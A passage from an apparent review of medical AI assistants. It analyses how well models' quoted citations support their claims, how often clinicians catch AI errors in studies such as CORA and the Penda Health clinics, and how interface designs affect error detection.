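| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The three lowest-ranked models lost many claims early in the evaluation. Claude Haiku 4.5 misquoted its source in 31% of its citations. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, and the researchers credited a citation only to the nearest claim before it. When they credited each citation to as many as five preceding claims, the model's coverage rose from 49.6% to 86.3%. Its low initial coverage was therefore partly a matter of formatting, but a doctor who sees five references after the last sentence still has to work out which claim each one supports.

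The other eleven models quoted accurately for more than 90% of their claims, and most of their claims that failed did so at the last stage. Claude Opus 5 misquoted no sources, but its quotes fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. Almost all its other claims were partly supported, and most of these contained a detail that was not in the quote, such as the week for starting aspirin.

Less often, a claim changed the meaning of the quote. A model might turn "should" into "must", extend a recommendation for people with diabetes to everyone, or present an association as a cause. This happened in about 8% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 4.5% of GPT-5.4's. These changes can mislead a doctor more than a missing detail can, but she can catch them by comparing the claim with the quote.

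Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences, which need more evidence, and this explains part of its low score. Its quotes fully supported sentences of under 25 words 59.3% of the time, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4. For sentences of 35 words or more, the figures were 28.1% and 72.1%.

Another reason for the shortfall is that the researchers had asked for short quotes. They repeated the test, changing only one instruction to ask for a passage that supports every point of the claim. GPT-5.4's rate of full support rose from 75.6% to 88.2%, and Claude Opus 5's from 37.1% to 54.0%. Across all models, the quotes became 27% longer. Developers can therefore get much better support by asking for it, though doctors will have somewhat more to read.

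Most of the missing evidence was in sections the answering model had read. When a claim contained an unsupported addition, the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Flash search those sections for a passage that supported it, then used text matching to check that the passage was real. This raised Claude Opus 5's rate to 85.1%. However, only one model judged whether the recovered passages were sufficient, so the figures in the last column may be slightly too high.

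The ranking of the two models is more reliable than the exact percentages. In two repeat runs, GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims, and one agreed with the automated judge on 91.4% of them and the other on 88.6%. When Grok 4.3 was the judge instead, every model scored lower. Among claims with accurate quotes, the share rated fully supported fell from 76.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 37.8% to 29.6% for Claude Opus 5.

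The conditions favoured the models. The researchers wrote the questions from the guidelines, so an answer almost always existed, and rates could be lower on questions that the library only partly covers. All four guidelines also come from preventive cardiology and diabetes care, where recommendations are numerous and explicit. A neurologist asking about a rare form of encephalitis would often have to rely on case series, with no explicit recommendations to quote.

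### From single claims to whole answers

A doctor usually acts on an answer as a whole. If each claim has probability *s* of being fully supported and the claims are independent, the probability that all *n* claims in an answer are fully supported is *s*ⁿ. At GPT-5.4's rate of 75.6%, the probability for an answer with three claims is 0.756³, or about 43%. For Claude Opus 5, the probability is about 5%.

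Claims in the same answer are probably not independent, because a hard question can weaken the support for all of them. Among GPT-5.4's three-claim answers, 75.6% would be fully supported if each answer's claims were either all fully supported or all not. Only about 27% (1 − 3 × 0.244) would be fully supported if no answer had more than one claim without full support. The true figure lies somewhere between.

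This arithmetic helps in interpreting SourceCheckup, an earlier audit of the web sources that language models cite for medical questions. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and others published it in *Nature Communications* in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the audit found that at least half of a model's responses lacked full support. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that models with retrieval had the problem too. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of AI systems that search the web, cites a figure of up to 90% of medical responses.

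Those figures look similar to the 57% of three-claim answers in which GPT-5.4 would give at least one inadequate quote, but the tests differed. SourceCheckup assessed whether the cited sources supported the statements, while Zhang and colleagues assessed whether a quote of a line or two did. Their figures after the search for better quotes are more comparable with SourceCheckup's. By that measure, 92.7% of GPT-5.4's claims were supported, so about 80% of three-claim answers would have full support somewhere in the text the model had read. Models have probably improved since SourceCheckup, but its questions were also not confined to four well-organised guidelines, as Zhang and colleagues' were.

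### Support and correctness

A claim can be true even if the displayed quote does not fully support it. Starting aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy is standard advice, but the doctor cannot confirm it from the quote, so she has to open the guideline or rely on what she knows.

Missing support is therefore a weak warning sign. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, 63 of which lack full support, and its only four errors are among those 63. A doctor who looked up all 63 would find one error in about every 16 searches. If better quotes cut the 63 to 15, with the same four errors still among them, she would find one in about every four. Better quotes would make checking more worthwhile even if the answers did not improve.

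A claim can be fully supported and still be wrong, because the quote behind it may exactly match an outdated guideline. The library at Johns Hopkins contained both the 2019 guideline on preventing cardiovascular disease and the 2026 guideline on cholesterol, which overlap on statins. Where the newer guideline changes the advice, a claim taken from the older one would still count as fully supported.

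Accurate quotes can also come from one-sided sources, such as the older papers in favour of stents. Tayebi Arasteh's collection of claims includes 395 standard practices that trials later overturned. Most had looked well supported before those trials, and he used them to separate the strength of the evidence for a claim from its truth.

A recommendation can be current, strong and exactly quoted but meant for people unlike the patient being treated. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well ten AI systems connect evidence to individual patients, using 1,536 test items written in Chinese by physicians. Every system scored at least 97% on 319 multiple-choice questions about what guidelines recommend.

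A harder part of the test used 365 laboratory reports that gave little clinical context and did not state what was wrong. The systems had to recognise the problem, find the evidence that applied and make a recommendation. They scored between 18.2% and 44.7% of the available points, with OpenEvidence highest. On average, they earned 77.0% of the points for picking out the relevant facts, but only 16.5% of the points for matching those facts to evidence, which required stating the applicable rule and naming its source.

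They scored higher, at 0.366, for applying the evidence, so some of the loss came from not stating the rule or its source. Physicians also disagreed most about whether an answer had applied evidence correctly. Even so, the gap between 97% on guideline questions and these scores is too large for grading to explain. Most of the Johns Hopkins questions named a topic or described a patient who fitted a particular subsection, which makes it much easier to match evidence to the patient.

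Citations are least help with omissions, such as the missing brain scan for a sudden headache. To find what an answer leaves out, researchers need an independent list of what it should contain. Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, took theirs from the conclusions of more than 9,000 Cochrane systematic reviews. They split both the AI system's answer and the reviewers' conclusion into single facts. Precision measures how many of the answer's facts the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions:

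precision = (share supported) × (1 − share contradicted).

Recall is the share of the reviewers' conclusions that appear in the answer. Suppose an answer contains five facts, and the review supports four and contradicts one. Its precision is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the reviewers reached eight conclusions and the answer includes two, its recall is 0.25. F1, which combines precision and recall, is then about 0.36.

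Jung and colleagues tested publicly available systems, including OpenEvidence and Google's AI Overview, and found F1 scores from 0.361 to 0.522, even though the systems could find the Cochrane review itself. The answers were often incomplete and sometimes contradicted the review. The scoring is severe, because a true fact that is not in the review lowers precision. The two medical experts who checked the method agreed on 83% of the recall labels but only 69% of the precision labels, so the evidence that answers omit information is stronger than the evidence that they contain errors. In the example, the doctor could find the contradiction by checking all five facts against their sources, but she would have to read the review to learn of the six missing conclusions.

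## Whether clinicians notice wrong answers

In the most informative studies of whether clinicians notice an assistant's errors, clinicians first make a decision on their own, then see advice that is sometimes wrong, and then keep or change their decision.

### Two rates of reliance

A physician who changes her answer after reading an assistant's advice may be correcting a mistake or making one. Average accuracy combines the two, so it can rise even while the advice spoils some answers that were right. To separate them, Chanda and colleagues adopted a framework by Schemmer and others that measures appropriate reliance with two rates:

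- Relative AI reliance is the share of a clinician's wrong answers that she changes to the right one when the AI's advice is right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of her right answers that she keeps when the AI's advice is wrong.

A clinician who follows all advice has an AI reliance of 100% and a self-reliance of 0%, and one who ignores all advice has the reverse. Ideally both rates would be 100%. Neither rate covers questions that the clinician and the AI both get wrong, although those are also bad for the patient.

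### Forty-six physicians and a dermatology assistant

Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries to test CORA, their dermatology assistant. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after residency, and three were still residents. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The researchers did not mention in the invitations that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

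The physician first chose an answer alone. She then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and marked whether each passage supported that answer. The researchers instructed her to judge support separately from whether she thought the answer was correct. Finally, she kept or changed her own answer. The software highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage, and the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that a source's reputation would not affect the ratings.

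Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. After seeing CORA's answer, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. The published counts also make it possible to work out how they did when CORA was right and when it was wrong:

| | Physician right alone | Physician right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) |
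| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| All 736 decisions | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) |

Physicians started with a wrong answer in 171 of the decisions where CORA was right, and corrected it in 110, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. They started with a right answer in 48 of the decisions where CORA was wrong, and kept it in 31, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%. They therefore gave up about one right answer in three when CORA contradicted it, but they were not simply deferring to the software, since that would have brought their self-reliance close to zero.

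Those figures account for only 17 of the 23 spoiled answers. The other six must come from the 473 decisions in which the physician and CORA were both right at first. In those six, the physician then switched to a wrong answer. She may have found the cited passages unconvincing and begun to doubt herself, or clicked the wrong option. Only the 17 are signs of misplaced trust in CORA.

In the remaining 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong. None of these ended with the right answer, so reading the evidence never led the physician to it. All 110 corrections came from cases in which CORA had given the right answer.

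### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Both rates depended heavily on what the physician thought of the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Wrong answers corrected by right advice | Right answers kept against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

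When CORA was wrong and its citations did not seem to support its answer, physicians almost always kept their own correct answer, which is the intended effect of showing evidence. When a citation did seem to support the wrong answer, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Physicians also rejected correct advice in 33 of 50 cases when they saw no support for it.

Three physicians judged whether the citations supported each of CORA's answers to 192 questions. At least two of the three saw support for 80.2% of the answers. CORA was right on 92.9% of these and 65.8% of the rest. These percentages imply 24 wrong answers, including 11 that most raters thought were supported by a citation. Apparent support is therefore a useful sign that an answer is right, but relying on it alone would have missed nearly half of the errors.

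The physicians had to spot for themselves the mismatches between answer and source that automated citation scores are designed to detect. For example, a source passage might recommend ivermectin cream for rosacea (a chronic facial rash) with pimples, when the patient has only redness.

A textbook can be out of date, and so can the answer key of an examination question, so Chanda and colleagues go too far when they argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. In some of the 15 cases, the physician may have read the passage correctly and been misled by its content. A newer source might have helped her then, but better reading would not have.

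The difference between 34.8% and 92.0% is based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, but they do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause is less certain, because the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so trust in the answer may have made some of them more likely to rate the passages as supporting it. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly attach supporting, merely related and contradictory passages to right and wrong answers.

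The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and none that used ordinary reference works. It therefore can't show how much of the 11.8-point gain came from the evidence, or how much a textbook would have achieved. Physicians might also have improved simply by thinking about each question a second time, but the counts give little sign of it. If second thoughts were doing much of the work, some of the 44 answers for which CORA was no help should have come right, and none did. (CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged further thought, so this is not conclusive.)

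Checking was also easier in this study than it is in practice. The physicians could not continue until they had rated every passage, the important sentences were highlighted, and no patients were waiting. The results show what physicians do with evidence once they have looked at it, under fairly good conditions, but not how often they look at it.

### Experience and training

Research on radiologists had found a similar problem before language models came into wide clinical use. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide the next step, such as a routine check or a biopsy. The suggested categories were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to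 trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They were hardly more accurate than the beginners when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, they gave the right answer more than twice as often as the beginners, though still less than half the time.

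The size of these drops is weak evidence about routine screening. Sánchez points out that the researchers simulated the AI system, that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that nothing depended on the readings. Also, only five of the readers were very experienced.

Experience protected readers more strongly in a neuroradiology experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, with and without AI. On some scans the software marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced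 readers.

Experience in a specialty seems to help clinicians notice wrong answers because they can compare the assistant's suggestion with their own view. A senior surgeon who asks a general assistant about thyroid medication may therefore be more like an inexperienced clinician than an experienced one in the ability to notice an error.

Training in the weaknesses of AI might help clinicians notice its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and conventional resources.

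Half the physicians got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. The other half got a set in which three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with the unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

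These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the flawed set did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large, roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of the participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

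The 20-hour course in the trial did not prevent the problem, but it may still have helped, since, as Sánchez notes, there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether a half-wrong assistant is worse than none. According to Chanda and colleagues, the wrong advice in earlier trials of this kind came without displayed evidence, so physicians had to catch errors from their own knowledge or by checking other sources. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that showing accuracy cues beside the recommendations improved physicians' scores, which suggests that better design may help when training is not enough.

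### Errors that survive editing

The trial in Pakistan measured how much wrong advice lowers physicians' scores. A simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, comes closer to measuring how often doctors notice errors. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages and could edit each one before sending it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelt a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

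PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average doctor missed about two-thirds of the flawed AI drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treats edits as a sign of careful review will overestimate how many errors its staff catch.

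Only five doctors noticed the problem with the child's message. The draft about stomach viruses may have read well enough, but its fault was that it contained no warning. Radiologists have the same difficulty when AI fails to flag something it should. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also spent less time looking at the cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Likewise, a doctor may be less likely to think of something an assistant omits than if she had not asked it at all, though no study has tested this with cited answers.

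A doctor can also judge a case correctly and still act on wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an experiment in which radiology residents read breast images alongside risk estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where a resident chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, the resident still changed the patient's management to match the estimate. Studies that measure only diagnosis would count those cases as successes.

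Simulations like Biro's may exaggerate how many bad messages reach patients, because doctors in practice often do not use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from usage logs that 75 health professionals in a New York health system used 19.4% of the AI-written drafts. Low use limits the damage bad drafts can do, but it is not evidence that doctors notice errors, since they may ignore a draft without reading it.

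### Harmful advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from real care comes from Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that the company Penda Health had built into the patient records of its 16 primary care clinics. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. They pressed a button to send the notes from a visit, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, and received written feedback that they could use or ignore. From July to September 2024, clinicians used the assistant in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations.

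A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these encounters. They judged 99% of the responses in line with local guidelines, but found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). Of these, 37 raised major safety concerns and 78 raised minor ones. The most common problems were recommending an unsuitable drug and omitting an important possible diagnosis.

| What happened to the harmful recommendation | Encounters |
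|---|---|
| The clinician appeared to adopt it fully | 25 |
| The clinician appeared to adopt it partly | 42 |
| The clinician did not act on it | 48 |

Of the 115 pieces of harmful advice, 67 (58%) reached the final record at least in part. Clinicians probably didn't recognize all of the other 48 as errors, because they often ignored the tool altogether, changing nothing in response to it in 62% of all encounters. If they had been filtering out harmful advice, they should have ignored it more often than advice in general, but they ignored it in only 42% of cases.

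The two percentages measure slightly different things. A harmful recommendation might appear in the final record because the clinician had already written the same thing in her notes, in which case the assistant failed to correct a mistake but did not cause it. Still, nothing in the review suggests that clinicians were good at telling harmful recommendations from useful ones.

Follow-up found no adverse outcomes from the harmful recommendations. That is reassuring, but 67 cases are too few to rule out occasional serious harm. When an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is roughly 3/*n*, which here is 3/67, or about 4.5%. This assumes that the follow-up would have found any harm.

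The assistant's advice also reduced or removed a risk in 118 encounters. The reviewers had safety concerns about the clinicians' own initial notes in 547 encounters, and rated the potential harm as severe in 112 of these and life-threatening in 25. By a simple count, the assistant made the record safer in more encounters than it made it more dangerous, but not by a large margin. Clinicians adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations, while most of the risks in their own notes remained. Agweyu and colleagues cite this imbalance as a reason for better design, local safeguards and trials that measure patient outcomes.

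Another field study found little sign that doctors copy what AI writes wholesale. In the randomised trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers did barely better than chance at telling from physicians' notes whether the physician had received the chatbot's assessment of the patient. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But the analysis did not look separately at cases in which the chatbot was wrong, and a few bad decisions would hardly show up in a comparison of whole sets of notes.

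### How often clinicians open the sources

There appear to be no published figures on how often clinicians click on an assistant's citations, though the companies could presumably count the clicks. The best available evidence is a set of NBC News interviews with doctors about their use of OpenEvidence. Most said they open the sources only when a result is unexpected, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. Only a few doctors were interviewed, and they may have overstated how carefully they check.

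Doctors who use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, report correcting those notes at very different rates. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use scribes. Of these, 41% said they correct nearly all the notes, while 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. Checking a cited answer takes more effort than checking a scribe's notes, because the doctor has to open and read a new source, whereas she has just heard the consultation herself.

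Opening a source only when an answer is surprising has some merit. In the CORA study, physicians had to look at the evidence every time, but the counts allow a rough estimate of what would happen if they looked only when CORA's answer differed from their own. The answers differed in at least 219 decisions, 171 in which only CORA was right and 48 in which only the physician was. They may also have differed in some of the 44 decisions in which both were wrong. Physicians would therefore have looked at the evidence in 30% to 36% of decisions, including at least 48 of the 92 in which CORA was wrong.

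A doctor who checks sources only when an answer surprises her can miss errors that match what she already believes. If she thinks a drug is safe in pregnancy and the assistant agrees, she has no reason to open the source that would correct them both. On questions outside her specialty, she may not know what answer to expect, so a wrong dose would not surprise her either.

A clinician's surprise at an answer is also weak evidence that the assistant is wrong. When CORA and the physician disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 171 of 219 cases (78%). A doctor who learns that the assistant is usually right when they disagree will have less and less reason to open the source, and time pressure is another reason not to.

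### Vigilance and the net gain

Some researchers share AHRQ's doubt that people review AI output reliably. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased AI models. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7%. It was 63.9% when the models also explained their predictions, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The researchers suggested that clinicians may be unable to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

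One counterargument is that assisted physicians still do better on average. In the CORA study, they changed nearly five times as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Without an assistant, a doctor would sometimes ask a colleague, who can also be wrong. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

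The net gain depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the CORA study, seeing the answer raised physicians' accuracy by 16.1 percentage points when CORA was right and lowered it by 18.5 points when it was wrong. If *e* is the assistant's error rate, the average change in points is

16.1 × (1 − *e*) − 18.5 × *e*.

At CORA's error rate of 12.5%, this gives the observed gain of 11.8 points. The gain disappears only when *e* reaches 16.1 / (16.1 + 18.5), or about 47%. An assistant could therefore be wrong quite often and still raise average accuracy, if the doctors and questions were like those in the study. The gain would be smaller for doctors who would otherwise have looked up the answer, because the physicians in the study had no reference works when they answered alone.

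The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. If each of the 23 spoiled answers had done more than about 4.8 times as much harm as each of the 110 corrections prevented, the assistance would have done more harm than good. Nobody knows the real ratio. It is probably much lower for most questions about skin conditions, but it could be that high for a question about thrombolysis in a stroke.

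The most important finding for the case for showing evidence is that the net gain came from CORA's right answers. If every physician had copied CORA, accuracy would have been 87.5%, higher than the 82.6% they achieved by weighing its advice. Medical Economics reports the same pattern more widely, saying that people who double-check an AI that performs better than they do make its results worse. However, copying CORA would have repeated its errors in all 92 decisions it got wrong, including the 31 that physicians got right. If the physicians had taken all of CORA's right advice and kept all their own right answers, they would have reached 94.0%. Physicians who could tell good advice from bad would therefore be valuable, but the physicians in this study fell well short of that with the evidence in front of them.

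The net gain is a good reason to let doctors use an accurate assistant, but it does not show that they will catch the assistant's errors. On the questions CORA got wrong, doctors did worse than they had done alone. The detection rate may also fall as assistants improve. The message study suggests that its doctors may have grown less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, even though more than a fifth contained errors. Doctors who see one error in 50 answers may catch a smaller share of errors. On the other hand, they may take more care with real patients than with invented ones. No study has measured detection with current assistants at realistic error rates.

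Until someone does, a hospital would be unwise to assume that its doctors catch most errors. The share they catch affects the confidence threshold the hospital should set for an assistant to answer. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, that threshold was 90%. It would fall to about 47% if doctors caught 90% of errors, but only to about 86% if they caught a third, as in the message study.

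## Interface designs tested for better error detection

Clinicians often miss an assistant's errors even when they can see the evidence, so researchers have tried changing how the assistant presents its answers. They have varied the kind of explanation, asked clinicians to commit to an answer first, required a check before clinicians accept the advice, and laid out the evidence claim by claim.

Papers on these designs often treat three different results as success: users trust the assistant more, reject more of its advice, or get better at telling right advice from wrong (discrimination). The invented figures below are for a doctor who sees 100 answers, ten of them wrong.

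| Interface | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 6 |
| One that raises trust | 88 | 9 |
| One that raises suspicion | 60 | 3 |
| One that improves discrimination | 80 | 3 |

The suspicious doctor avoids three errors but rejects 20 correct answers. Doctors can avoid errors without rejecting more correct answers only if they get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Neither an average score nor a trust rating can show whether they have.

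### Kinds of explanation

A step-by-step explanation could let a doctor find the point at which the reasoning goes wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly gave each radiologist either no AI advice or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

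- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, with a short justification for each;
- step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, that led to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The single diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, and neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their more detailed figures give the share of readings in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's, or the first one on its list:

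| Model's output | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed advice with step-by-step reasoning about as often as advice with a single diagnosis, so the reasoning did not make them better at rejecting errors. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was faulty, they followed the diagnosis in 94.0% of readings. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the images, but this result would be unexpected if they were using the reasoning to judge the advice.

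Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But they found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, though they note that this also removed cases in which the advice made the most difference. The experiment also contained few errors to detect, as the model was wrong in four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with the single diagnosis and seven with the list.

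The result for the list is clearer. Radiologists who saw it accepted more wrong diagnoses than the other groups did, and somewhat fewer right ones. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. The experiment tested diagnoses, not treatments, but it suggests that a ranked list, which the FDA's guidance prefers to a single directive, may do little to make clinicians weigh the options themselves.

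A fluent explanation can also persuade people who cannot judge it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a skin-image model's bare prediction and confidence level with three kinds of explanation: a heat map of the image areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, and a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

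In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether 12 images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten images and wrong on two. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy after they saw the AI's output, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
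| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points, but also did the most harm when the AI was wrong. They raised participants' trust in the AI without helping them distinguish its correct predictions from its wrong ones, and this produced an overall gain because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. The language model wrote its explanation to fit the prediction, so when the AI called a harmless mole melanoma, the explanation described features of melanoma. Participants also found it hard to tell good explanations from poor ones.

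In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in an image without a list of options. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with the written explanation, but the difference was not significant (Digital Health Insights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. Orson Xu, the lead researcher, told MIT News that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, "so a bad explanation gets caught" (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

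The figures are weak evidence for that because the physicians named the right disease in only 11.5% of cases without AI, which left few right answers that a wrong prediction could change. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that expertise gave some protection.

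Written explanations did help the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could help physicians choose which answers to check, although the researchers did not test whether it does.

Other studies of explanations are inconclusive. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Umerenkov and others in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) proposes that such effects occur because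 displayed reasoning can make a model seem to understand more than it does.

Surveys of which format physicians prefer cannot replace counting errors. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a box drawn on the image together with a written report. Half of the participants nevertheless trusted the AI's false diagnoses.

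### Committing to an answer first

A doctor who sees the assistant's answer before forming her own may anchor on it, adjusting her view too little from that starting point. Two possible remedies are to have her answer first and to have the software compare her answer with the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) combined both remedies in a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, described in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

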